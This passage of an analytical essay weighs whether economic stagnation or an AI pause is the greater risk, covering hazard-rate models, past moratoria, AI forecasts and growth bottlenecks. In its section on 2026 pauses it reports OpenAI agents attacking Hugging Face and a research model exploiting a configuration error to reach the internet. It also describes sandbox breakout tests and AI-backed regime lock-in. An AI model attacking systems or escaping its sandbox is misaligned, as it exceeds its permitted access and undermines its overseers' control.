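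There is some evidence that stagnation makes catastrophe more likely. Markus Brückner and Hans Peter Grüner (2010) studied 16 European countries from 1970 to 2002 and found that when growth was one percentage point lower, the vote share of far-right and nationalist parties was up to one percentage point higher. Sahil Chinoy and colleagues (2023) found that people who grew up when the economy was growing more slowly were more likely to believe that one group's gain is another's loss. Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti (2004) used changes in rainfall to estimate how economic shocks affect civil war in Africa. They found that a fall in growth of five percentage points raised the chance of conflict in the following year by about half.

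But a sudden fall in income is different from a long period without growth. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch (2016) examined more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries since 1870. They found that the far-right vote rose by about 30% after financial crises, with no similar rise after ordinary recessions. This suggests voters may be reacting more to bank failures and bailouts than to slow growth.

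The historical record is also mixed. The Great Depression helped bring Hitler to power in Germany, but in the United States it led to the New Deal, which Friedman recognises as an exception to his theory. Japan has grown slowly since the early 1990s and has remained peaceful and democratic, although a nationalist party made large gains there in 2025. The First World War began after decades of rising incomes and expanding trade, and growth had helped the combatants pay for their battleships.

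Even a large political effect might add little to the risk of extinction. The specialists put the extinction risk from nuclear war at about 0.007% a year. If stagnation's effect on politics doubled that risk, it would add about 1.4 percentage points over two centuries. Worse politics could do more harm by making governments less able to cooperate over AI, and someone who expects relations between governments to keep deteriorating has a reason to want AI built sooner. But growth from AI would improve politics in the way Friedman describes only if most people's incomes rose. If AI mainly enriched its owners while other people lost their jobs, it could cause the same resentment as stagnation.

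## Whether stagnation could be permanent, and whether delaying AI could make it so

Two centuries of stagnation might add a few percentage points to the risk of extinction, but permanent stagnation with today's weapons would almost certainly end in catastrophe. The danger therefore depends heavily on how long a stagnant world would take to recover. MacAskill and Lifland both think recovery could take centuries, and MacAskill takes seriously the possibility of ten thousand years. People who fear permanent stagnation also worry that a temporary delay to AI could become a permanent ban.

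### Recovery or catastrophe, whichever comes first

In a simple model, the world is always in one of three states: growth, stagnation or catastrophe. Catastrophe is an absorbing state, which means the world can't leave it. Stagnation is absorbing only if there is no way back to growth. Otherwise, a stagnant world has a hazard rate m, the probability per year of catastrophe, and an exit rate e, the probability per year that it resumes sustained growth.

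If both rates are constant, the chance that the world is still stagnant after t years is exp(−(m + e)t). The chance that catastrophe comes during the next short period dt is m × exp(−(m + e)t) dt. Adding this up over all future time gives the probability that catastrophe comes before recovery:

m / (m + e)

The table uses hazard rates of 0.1% a year, from the Stern Review, and 0.02% a year, which specialists' estimates imply for extinction through nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

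| Exit rate per year | Catastrophe first, if m is 0.1% | Catastrophe first, if m is 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 2% |
| 1 in 500 | 33% | 9% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 83% | 50% |
| Zero | 100% | 100% |

Stagnation can therefore be very dangerous even if it isn't permanent. If recovery takes 500 years on average and the hazard rate is 0.1% a year, a stagnant world has a one-in-three chance of never recovering. Some of that risk would exist in a growing world too, but a world that recovers could stagnate again. If each period of stagnation carried a 9% risk, the total risk over seven periods would be about 50%.

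The exit rate is much harder to estimate than the hazard rate, and a long stagnation would be evidence that it is low. Suppose people initially think an exit rate of 1 in 100 per year is as likely as one of 1 in 5,000. If 300 years pass without recovery, they should be about 95% confident that the lower rate is correct.

### MacAskill's 35% and Lifland's 5%

In an endnote to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill gave stagnation this century a 35% probability, making it the most likely of the four paths he considered. Lifland gives it 5%. He and four other members of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, also got 5% when they combined their estimates, which ranged from 1% to 10%. These figures are for growth slowing without a global catastrophe, so they may include slowdowns in which people still get richer.

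Most of the gap comes from different expectations about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Lifland infers MacAskill's probability of transformative AI from other probabilities in the same endnote.

| Probability | MacAskill | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI this century | about 33% | 80% |
| Stagnation, if there is no such AI | 52% | 25% |
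| Stagnation this century | 35% | 5% |

MacAskill would put the chance of stagnation at about 10% if he adopted Lifland's odds for AI but kept his own view of a world without it. If he kept his own odds for AI but adopted Lifland's view of a world without it, he would put the chance at about 17%. Both wrote in 2022, and MacAskill now takes much earlier dates for human-level AI seriously, so his estimate would presumably be lower today.

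The rest of the gap is partly about research productivity. MacAskill calculates that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800 while productivity has grown no faster than before. Lifland roughly accepts the effort figure, but thinks true progress might be 5 to 50 times faster than it was, because the statistics miss so much. An error that large is implausible, as with the American figures. He also argues, more plausibly, that research may take years to affect output.

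MacAskill and Lifland also disagree about how long stagnation would last. MacAskill imagines someone who is 90% sure it would last only a couple of centuries but sees a 10% chance that it would last ten thousand years. The expected length is then 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000, or 1,180 years, of which 1,000 come from the unlikely case. Lifland expects 600 years and puts the chance of ten thousand years or more at less than 2%.

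Expected length is a poor guide to the danger, though, because a civilisation can only be destroyed once. At a hazard rate of 0.02% a year, MacAskill's mixture of short and very long stagnations carries about a 12% risk of catastrophe, while a stagnation of exactly 600 years carries about 11%. The choice between the two estimates of length therefore barely affects extinction risk at this rate, but it matters far more to people who fear stagnation itself. If MacAskill's example represents his view, he thinks there is about a 3.5% chance that a stagnation will begin this century and last ten thousand years. Lifland thinks the chance is less than 0.1%.

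### What could prevent recovery

Since a single region could end the stagnation, the exit rate depends on how independent regions are. Suppose the world has 20 regions, and each has a 1-in-2,000 chance per year of restarting growth. If they are independent, the exit rate for the whole world is about 1 in 100 per year. If they share one culture or government and so succeed or fail together, it is only 1 in 2,000. With a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per year, this difference raises the chance of catastrophe before growth restarts from 9% to 67%.

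The regions are not independent now, as MacAskill points out, because much of the world already shares a culture. Lifland doubts that anyone could enforce uniformity for millennia without very advanced technology, and puts the chance of it below 5%. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2022, because a government can already use AI to read its citizens' messages and search its camera footage. A world could therefore conceivably stagnate after acquiring tools of control that earlier empires lacked, but someone would still have to unite it and keep it united for hundreds of generations.

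Population decline is another obstacle, because fewer people means fewer places where growth could restart. In *Fertility*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson tells the philosopher Agnes Callard that people he surveyed rated 16 ways fertility might recover, and thought the most likely was the growth of an insular subculture with large families, like the Amish. Hanson fears that such a group would keep its members by teaching them to despise the surrounding culture, and might abandon much of that culture's technology. In that case, population could recover long before innovation did.

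Hanson also mentions that at 1.4 children per woman, humanity would die out in about 1,600 years. He does not expect this to happen, but it means population decline alone cannot cause ten thousand years of stagnation, because fertility would have to return to about replacement for anyone to be left. In Jones's model, a population of constant size keeps innovating slowly, so something else, such as a hostile culture or government, would then have to stop innovation. A permanent plateau is therefore much less likely than a long decline.

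Repeated catastrophes, the obstacle that Lifland takes most seriously, could greatly prolong stagnation. Suppose that a society needs 200 undisturbed years to rebuild its universities and industries, and that disasters strike at random about once a century, each time undoing its progress. Rebuilding would take about 640 years on average. If disasters struck every 50 years on average, it would take nearly 2,700. In this example, halving the frequency of disasters shortens the stagnation by about three quarters, which supports Lifland's advice to concentrate on preventing them.

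### What old stagnations can tell us

A video by the YouTube channel A Happier World summarises MacAskill's chapter and gives two historical examples of stagnation. Living standards in ancient Greece improved greatly between 800 and 300 BC, then levelled off for a couple of centuries after Macedonia and later Rome conquered the city states. In the Islamic world, scientific progress slowed from the twelfth century onwards. Explanations include the Mongol invasions, the crusades and a turn from science to theology. Some historians doubt that the decline began so early, since Islamic astronomers were still doing original work in the fourteenth century.

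These stagnations were regional, so other places could continue the work. Scholars in Spain and Italy translated Arabic books into Latin, and Europeans built on them. In the podcast, Hanson notes that the Roman and Han Chinese empires declined at roughly the same time. Callard points out that the whole world has never declined for centuries, and Hanson concedes that this is some reason to doubt his prediction. She also reminds him that Thomas Malthus projected a long trend in population and food supply into the future shortly before it ended.

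The longest stagnation began before these examples and continued after them. For thousands of years before about 1800, living standards rose very little anywhere. This is evidence that humanity can go a very long time without sustained growth, but it is weak evidence about how long a recovery would take. Few people then could read, almost nobody did research for a living, and nobody had seen an economy grow steadily for generations. A stagnant society in the future would probably have written records of modern science and know that growth was possible, but it would also have already made the easiest inventions and used much of the accessible oil.

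Competition between states can end a restrictive policy, as it did in Japan. Its rulers severely limited foreign contact from the 1630s until American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades the country was industrialising. A world government would have no foreign rivals to force such a change.

### How a temporary pause could become permanent

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause in AI development could go wrong. In one, a pause introduced as a brief moratorium turns into a "de facto permaban". In another, people keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent.

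He compares this second possibility to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always wants to wait another minute. The people in charge of AI might likewise decide on every planned launch date that today is too soon. This could happen even if each of them were perfectly consistent. Healthy, middle-aged leaders have time to wait decades, and by then a new generation of healthy, middle-aged leaders has taken over.

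Competition would usually prevent such procrastination, so the danger depends on who imposes the pause. Bostrom is least worried about a leading company that pauses to take extra precautions, since its pause ends when competitors catch up. A government moratorium can last longer, particularly if it comes from a popular movement that makes superintelligence taboo. He thinks a tightly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue elsewhere.

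How long a ban is likely to last depends heavily on the rules for ending it. If governments have a 5% chance of lifting it each year, it has about a 0.6% chance of lasting a century. If the yearly chance is 0.5%, that rises to about 61%. A treaty that expires unless its members renew it is probably closer to the first case. The draft treaty from Yudkowsky and Soares, which a single country could keep in force, is probably closer to the second.

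### The record of earlier moratoria

| What people restricted | Started | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | 1974 | Scientists agreed to resume under safety rules in 1975 |
| US funding for experiments that could make flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous | 2014 | The government lifted the pause in 2017 |
| New nuclear power stations in Wisconsin | 1983 | The state repealed the law in 2016 |
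| New nuclear power stations in California | 1976 | The state has approved none since |
| Commercial whaling | Agreed in 1982 | The ban remains, but Japan and Norway still hunt |
| Pregnancies using gene-edited embryos | 1990s in some countries | Most countries with a policy still forbid them |

Recombinant DNA, in which scientists combine genes from different organisms, is the most encouraging case. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments until they understood the risks. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions that let most of the work resume. American officials relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated, and by 1982 diabetics could use human insulin made by modified bacteria. The people who called for the pause had a strong reason to find a way to end it, because they wanted to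 do the research.

California's nuclear power law shows how a conditional pause can last indefinitely. It forbids new nuclear power stations until the federal government has approved a proven way to permanently dispose of their most radioactive waste. The government has not done so in fifty years, and the companies that want to build reactors cannot meet the condition themselves. Wisconsin ended a similar ban after 33 years by repealing it.

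The ban on commercial whaling is probably the closest precedent for an international AI treaty. The International Whaling Commission promised to reassess the ban by 1990, but lifting it requires a three-quarters majority of members, which has never been reached. The ban has not stopped whaling everywhere, since Norway formally objected to it and kept hunting, and Japan left the commission in 2019.

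Restrictions on editing human embryos have lasted because many people object to the practice on moral grounds and few have needed it badly. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, had already done so despite the restrictions, and a court sent him to prison in 2019. American start-ups announced in 2025 that they would work on embryo editing, so even these restrictions may eventually weaken.

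These cases can't be used to estimate how often moratoria become permanent, because there are few of them and they were obviously chosen for being well known. AI has far more money behind it than whaling or embryo editing, which should make a ban harder to sustain, but nuclear power was restricted even though large companies and governments backed it. None of these restrictions stopped a technology everywhere, so they don't show how long a ban enforced worldwide would last.

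### The pauses of 2026

AI companies paused some of their work several times in 2026. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on 19 August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company restarted that run on 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026).

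In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the weaknesses they found. METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety groups, found further vulnerabilities in a separate review. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

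Anthropic's delay is longer, at least six weeks. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. He said he would extend the delay if safety had not improved enough by then, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. The company is still doing smaller-scale research, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), so it will lose somewhat less than six weeks of progress.

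Outsiders cannot easily check this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. The company had also told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. He also mentions a pause of the kind that worries Bostrom least, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei said this probably lost the company much of a several-month lead.

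The two OpenAI pauses ended within weeks, and Anthropic's had not reached its planned end by early December. Nobody has tried to make any of them permanent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for slower improvement in AI models but expected that progress would "still seem fast". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and he continues to oppose stopping development altogether.

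Some critics think the company pauses are much too short. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. On his optimistic assumption that AI would take six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level once it is improving itself, the waiting periods would add up to 84 days.

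Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. If China refused and was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. A successful agreement, however, could last for years and would be closer to the kind of ban that Bostrom fears. The 2026 pauses are weak evidence of how such an agreement would end, since any company could restart without asking anyone.

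Amodei's proposals for legislation fall in between. He suggests requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Regulators could also block models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes an earlier version of his idea as a system of checkpoints rather than an open-ended pause. But a checkpoint, like California's nuclear law, remains a block until someone can pass it. If researchers never learned to demonstrate that powerful AI was safe, the block would be permanent, though many people would consider that the right result.

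UA.News reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, responded to Amodei by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI may become. Even a permanent limit of this kind would not necessarily cause stagnation, because AI at or slightly above human level could still make up for the shortage of researchers in a shrinking population.

### AI forecasts and Hanson's deadline

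Hanson calculates on Overcoming Bias that his deadline for human-level AI is about 2097, or between roughly 2082 and 2116 depending on how fast population falls. These dates, like his estimate of 73 years' worth of innovation, assume normal growth, but innovation would slow after population peaks in the 2050s.

Most current forecasts are much earlier than this. In July 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus estimated that "weakly general AI" would arrive in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032, with more than 1,500 forecasters contributing to each estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a more demanding standard, AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree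 that artificial general intelligence exists before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

A ten-year delay would move the later Metaculus date to 2042, before the economy peaks in Hanson's model. It would move the experts' date to 2060, when that economy would still be about 93% of its peak size. On either forecast, the world would have plenty of capacity left to build AI.

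However, the experts' forecast also leaves considerable room for later dates, with only a 40% chance of AI by 2050 and an 80% chance before 2100. If AI required 65 years of innovation at the normal rate, counted from when Hanson wrote, it would arrive around 2158, about a century after the peak in his model, because innovation slows so much. If a delay set AI back by another ten years' worth of progress, the total needed would be 75 years, slightly more than the 73 he thinks are left, and AI would not arrive until population recovered. A short delay could therefore have a very large effect, but only if AI turns out to be much harder to build than most forecasters expect.

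An indefinite ban would increase the chance of stagnation even if AI were easy to build. Suppose an international pause had a 10% chance of becoming a ban that lasted the rest of the century. On Lifland's 2022 figures, such a ban would raise the chance of stagnation from 5% to 25%, so the pause would add about two percentage points. On MacAskill's, the pause would add slightly less, because he thought stagnation likely even without a ban. If stagnation lasted as long as each of them expected, the pause would add less than 0.2 points to the chance of stagnation lasting ten thousand years. But a government able to enforce the ban everywhere might also suppress other research. If half of the stagnations under such a ban lasted ten thousand years, the pause would create about a 1.3% chance of stagnation that long on Lifland's figures and a 2.6% chance on MacAskill's.

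## Whether advanced AI would end stagnation

By Lifland's and MacAskill's estimates, a world with transformative AI would not stagnate. That is almost true by definition, but it is less obvious that AI able to do most research would transform the economy. Such AI could make up for a shortage of scientists, but experiments, construction and official approval would still take time.

### Researchers nobody has to raise

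In Charles Jones's growth equation, only people do research, so a shrinking population eventually stops inventing. If computers can do a researcher's work, research effort depends on economic output instead of births, because output determines how many computers the world can build. Better technology then raises output, which pays for more computers, and their research improves technology further.

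AI would have to keep improving, though. If it made every human researcher 2.25 times as productive and then stopped improving, the ceiling on technology would rise from 1.6 to about 2.0 times today's level, assuming that population shrinks by 1% a year and that λ and β have the values used earlier. Even a tenfold gain would raise the ceiling only to 3.1 times today's level. The ceiling disappears if AI can do research without people, or if it keeps making each remaining researcher more productive fast enough to offset the population decline.

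### The steps that stay slow

Computer scientists use a rule called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a process becomes when only part of it speeds up. If a share p of the time goes to work that AI can do s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI can speed up only half of the work on a project, even doing that half instantly would only double the overall speed, because the other half would take as long as before. Suppose a new medicine needs four years of laboratory work and eight years of trials and official review. AI that finished the laboratory work instantly would cut the total from twelve years to eight.

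The law describes how long each project takes, but AI could also improve what goes into the slow steps, such as the drug candidates chosen for human trials. Roughly nine in ten of those candidates fail. If better selection by AI cut that to eight in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones applies similar reasoning to a laboratory with a fixed budget. Wages make up about two thirds of research spending, and machines, buildings and materials make up the rest. If everything in that last third became infinitely productive, Jones calculates, research would go 2.25 times as fast. It would go 1.5 times as fast because the machine tasks no longer took any time, and 1.5 times as fast again because the laboratory could spend the money it saved on people.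 If AI could perform only half of the machine tasks, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

The gains are much larger if AI also takes over work that people do now. The table gives the upper limits in his model, some of them calculated here from his formula.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
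| 75% | 36 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

These limits assume that every machine, including microscopes and particle accelerators, becomes infinitely good at its job. They also assume fairly strong bottlenecks, an assumption Benjamin Jones bases partly on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, although that study measured how researchers depend on one another rather than on machines. He points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists have not begun to understand the economy millions of times faster.

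He expects AI to speed up some fields much more than others. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so very capable AI could speed them up enormously. Drug development and particle physics depend on experiments and might speed up only modestly. The economy also has bottlenecks, because people need food, housing and medical care as well as software, so slow progress in some industries holds down the economy's average rate of progress.

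Benjamin Jones mainly asks what it would take to speed up research tenfold, but preventing stagnation requires much less. If population shrinks by 1% a year, each researcher must become about 4% more productive every year to keep technology growing by 1%. In his model, machines of unlimited ability would achieve this if the share of research tasks left to people halved about every 35 years. He calculates that even a lasting 1.44-fold speed-up, which would raise productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, would make people about 50 times as rich after 150 years.

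### Charles Jones's weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), a preliminary paper by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, estimates that 87% of productivity growth in the US economy between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if people had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950. Machines improve at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people do, so each task that moves to a machine starts improving faster. This supports the view that AI could sustain growth. But Jones and Tonetti identified the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement".

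In one set of projections, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if historical patterns continue. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, with incomes becoming infinite around 2060. The tasks that still need people hold growth back until machines can do nearly all of them.

Forecasts vary widely and depend heavily on their assumptions. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes a forecast, from the version available in early March, that output would be just 4% higher by 2040. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor objects that even Charles Jones's fastest scenario, with 13% growth by 2040, is too slow. He expects at least 30%, largely because he thinks automation will come sooner. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest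 for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly but still expects only a modest effect on medium-term growth.

Bottlenecks may delay the benefits of advanced AI more than its dangers. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a chain becomes stronger only when nearly all its links are strengthened, but breaks when one is damaged. An AI that is superhuman only at programming could help a criminal attack the financial system long before it did much for medicine or construction. Hastening AI could therefore bring the risks forward by more than the benefits.

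### What AI has done for output so far

Programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone else, and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools.

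| What they counted | Output after adopting AI, relative to matched developers |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review ("pull requests") | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Finished releases | 1.3 times |

Most of the extra code never became finished software. App stores also received more new apps, but total use of new apps did not rise. From the pattern in the table, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, meaning that one is a poor replacement for the other. Benjamin Jones's examples assume 0.5. At 0.25, his 2.25-fold limit would fall to about 1.7. However, Demirer and colleagues left out software that companies write for their own use, and they could judge quality only indirectly.

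*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with experience. The company came close to doubling output in the tenth month.

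Each reviewer then had about twice as many changes to check. Automated tools soon reviewed more of the code than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers did not later have to undo a larger share of changes, so average quality may not have suffered. But the company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and placed no limit on its use, and developers chose when to start. The researchers therefore treat the result as an upper bound on what a typical company could expect. The gains were also concentrated in newer code and barely appeared in the oldest code.

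Wider measures show smaller effects. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which covers 160,000 developers, estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised the amount of code people contribute by only 3.6%. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, about nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

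### Whether AI research can feed itself

Some people expect AI to overcome these limits by improving itself, with each generation helping to build a better one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this process would keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. In their model, it does so if

(return to research) × (research gained from better AI) × (better AI gained from better algorithms) > 1.

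They set the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent improving them have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and set the last term at 6.5. The process then sustains itself if one extra point on the index makes AI research about 15% more productive, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15.

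Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. They base this on engineers at Anthropic, who reported that AI made them four times as productive after models had improved by about 16 points. A 9% gain gives a product of about 0.6, and the engineers would have needed roughly a tenfold gain to reach the threshold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But the researchers think the gain per point has been rising, so AI could cross the threshold soon.

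AI does not have to sustain its own improvement to prevent stagnation. It can keep improving while companies keep buying more chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise finds that rapid progress can happen without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can end as research gets harder.

Crossing the threshold might not be enough either. AI could become very good at tasks that can be tested quickly and automatically, such as making other AI run faster, while improving slowly at running a hospital or designing an experiment. AI research would then accelerate without much effect on the wider economy.

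### Institutions are the hardest part

AI is therefore a promising remedy for a shortage of researchers. It could also help as ideas get harder to find, by combining knowledge from more fields than one person can master. Benjamin Jones regards this as one of its main possible advantages, because each human specialist knows a shrinking share of all knowledge.

Advanced AI is less promising as a remedy for stagnation where institutions are the problem. At the Vogtle nuclear plant, AI might have finished the detailed design before construction began and saved workers from redoing jobs. It could also have helped regulators read the application faster. But it could not have made regulators accept a safety argument or persuaded local people to welcome a reactor.

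The same institutions can restrict AI itself. American dockworkers won a contract in 2025 that keeps fully automated machinery out of ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition helped stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Olson's theory would predict such resistance, because workers and companies that stand to lose from AI have a strong reason to organise against it.

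Such resistance would slow AI's benefits but probably not block them everywhere. If one country lets AI design, test and build things while others refuse, its success will put pressure on the rest to follow. Governments can start reforming drug trials or building permits now, which would also make AI more useful when it arrives.

### A stagnation that AI brings about

AI could also make research more uniform. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 41 million scientific papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but studied a range of topics about 5% narrower. AI works best where there is already plenty of data, which may draw researchers towards established questions. The difference in output may overstate AI's benefit,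 because scientists who adopt AI may have been more productive anyway, and more papers do not necessarily mean more knowledge. If AI did triple research productivity, that would outweigh a 5% loss of variety.

Other studies suggest that some of the extra papers are poor. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) found that scientists posted at least a third more papers after they apparently began writing with language models. Among papers written with AI, those with more sophisticated prose were less likely to be published, the reverse of the usual pattern. Tulsi Suchak and colleagues (2025) counted formulaic papers that used one American health survey to link a single factor to a disease. They found about four a year until 2021 and 190 in the first ten months of 2024, and suspected that AI had made such papers easier to produce.

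The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that AI may increase the number of papers without improving understanding. They compare this to widening a road when a tollbooth is causing the delay. Their argument is strongest for AI that helps people write and weaker for AI that can check results and run experiments itself.

In a 2025 interview with Thiel, Douthat suggested that AI might produce endless acceptable films and ideas, put people out of work and deepen stagnation. Thiel agreed that this was quite possible, but still preferred to try AI because he thought the alternative was total stagnation.

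Concentrated control is a more serious danger. Cunningham and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could give political elites a temporary surge of power that they could use to take over institutions. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that advanced AI could then preserve a regime's goals for millions of years. Human rulers die and their successors change course, but a regime could copy an AI exactly and use it to watch for rebellion. If the regime also suppressed new technology, the result would be the permanent plateau Bostrom described.

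This weakens the case for haste even if stagnation is the only concern. In the earlier illustrative figures, an international pause added at most 2.6 percentage points to the chance of stagnation lasting ten thousand years. If hurrying AI raised the chance of an AI-backed regime that was just as stagnant and long-lasting by more than that, it would make such stagnation more likely overall.

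## Remedies for stagnation that do not need general AI

A government that wanted growth without the risks of general AI could find more researchers, run research better, remove obstacles to building and competition, raise the birth rate, change human biology, or use AI designed for single tasks. Most of these would help, but few could help indefinitely, because they raise quantities that have a maximum.

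Charles Jones's ceiling on technology offers a rough way to compare these remedies. With population shrinking by 1% a year and the values of λ and β used earlier, the ceiling is about 1.6 times today's level of technology. Doubling research effort immediately, and keeping it at twice what it would have been, would raise the ceiling to 1.9 times today's level.

### More researchers

About 1% of Americans do research, compared with one or two people in a thousand worldwide. If the American share grew by 2% a year, it would take 90 years to reach 6%. If every country that does research managed the same sixfold rise while its population shrank by 1% a year, the ceiling would rise from 1.6 to about 2.3 times today's level. This assumes that the new researchers would be as good as the present ones.

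Many talented people never get the chance to become inventors. Kenny reports that American children from the richest 1% of families are ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes, and that differences in maths scores do not explain the gap. Alex Bell and colleagues (2019), who made this comparison, calculated that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and poorer children invented at the same rate as white men from well-off families. Fewer than 12% of American inventors were women in 2016. Jean-Félix Brouillette (2021) estimated that removing the barriers women face could raise annual American growth by up to 0.3 percentage points over the next century.

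Other professions have already opened up in this way. White men made up 94% of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960, and 60% in 2010. Charles Jones credits the better use of talent with 40% of the growth in output per person over about that period, and 20% of the growth in output per worker. The first figure is higher largely because more women took paid jobs. A country can make this gain only once, because a profession that is already open to everyone has no excluded groups left to admit.

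Moving scientists to places where they can do better work is faster, because they are already trained. Agarwal, Gaulé and Smith (2021), in *Why U.S. Immigration Matters for the Global Advancement of Science*, followed medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Those who moved to the United States were up to six times as productive as those who moved to other countries, after allowing for earlier talent. Part of that gap may reflect who gets in, since American universities presumably pick the most promising applicants. But a good deal of talent goes to waste. Kenny cites a finding that contestants from poor countries later publish 35% less mathematics than contestants from rich countries with the same scores.

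Money is one obstacle. According to the Cato Institute's *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*, a summary of the same research, 66% of contestants from developing countries dream of studying in the United States and 25% manage it. Paying for the others could raise the scientific output of future generations of top talent by 42%. The IMF (2021) calls that figure an upper limit. Even if a 42% gain applied to all research, it would raise the ceiling only from 1.6 to about 1.7.

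Migration has limits as a remedy for a shrinking population. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that if Japan used immigration to keep its population constant for 200 years, only 5% of its people would be ethnically Japanese at the end. Admitting scientists involves far fewer people, so this is a weak objection to scholarships and work visas. A more serious problem is that fewer people may emigrate in the future. Kenny finds that emigration peaks when a country's income reaches about $10,000 per person, and expects more than 70% of the world's people to live in countries above that level by 2050.

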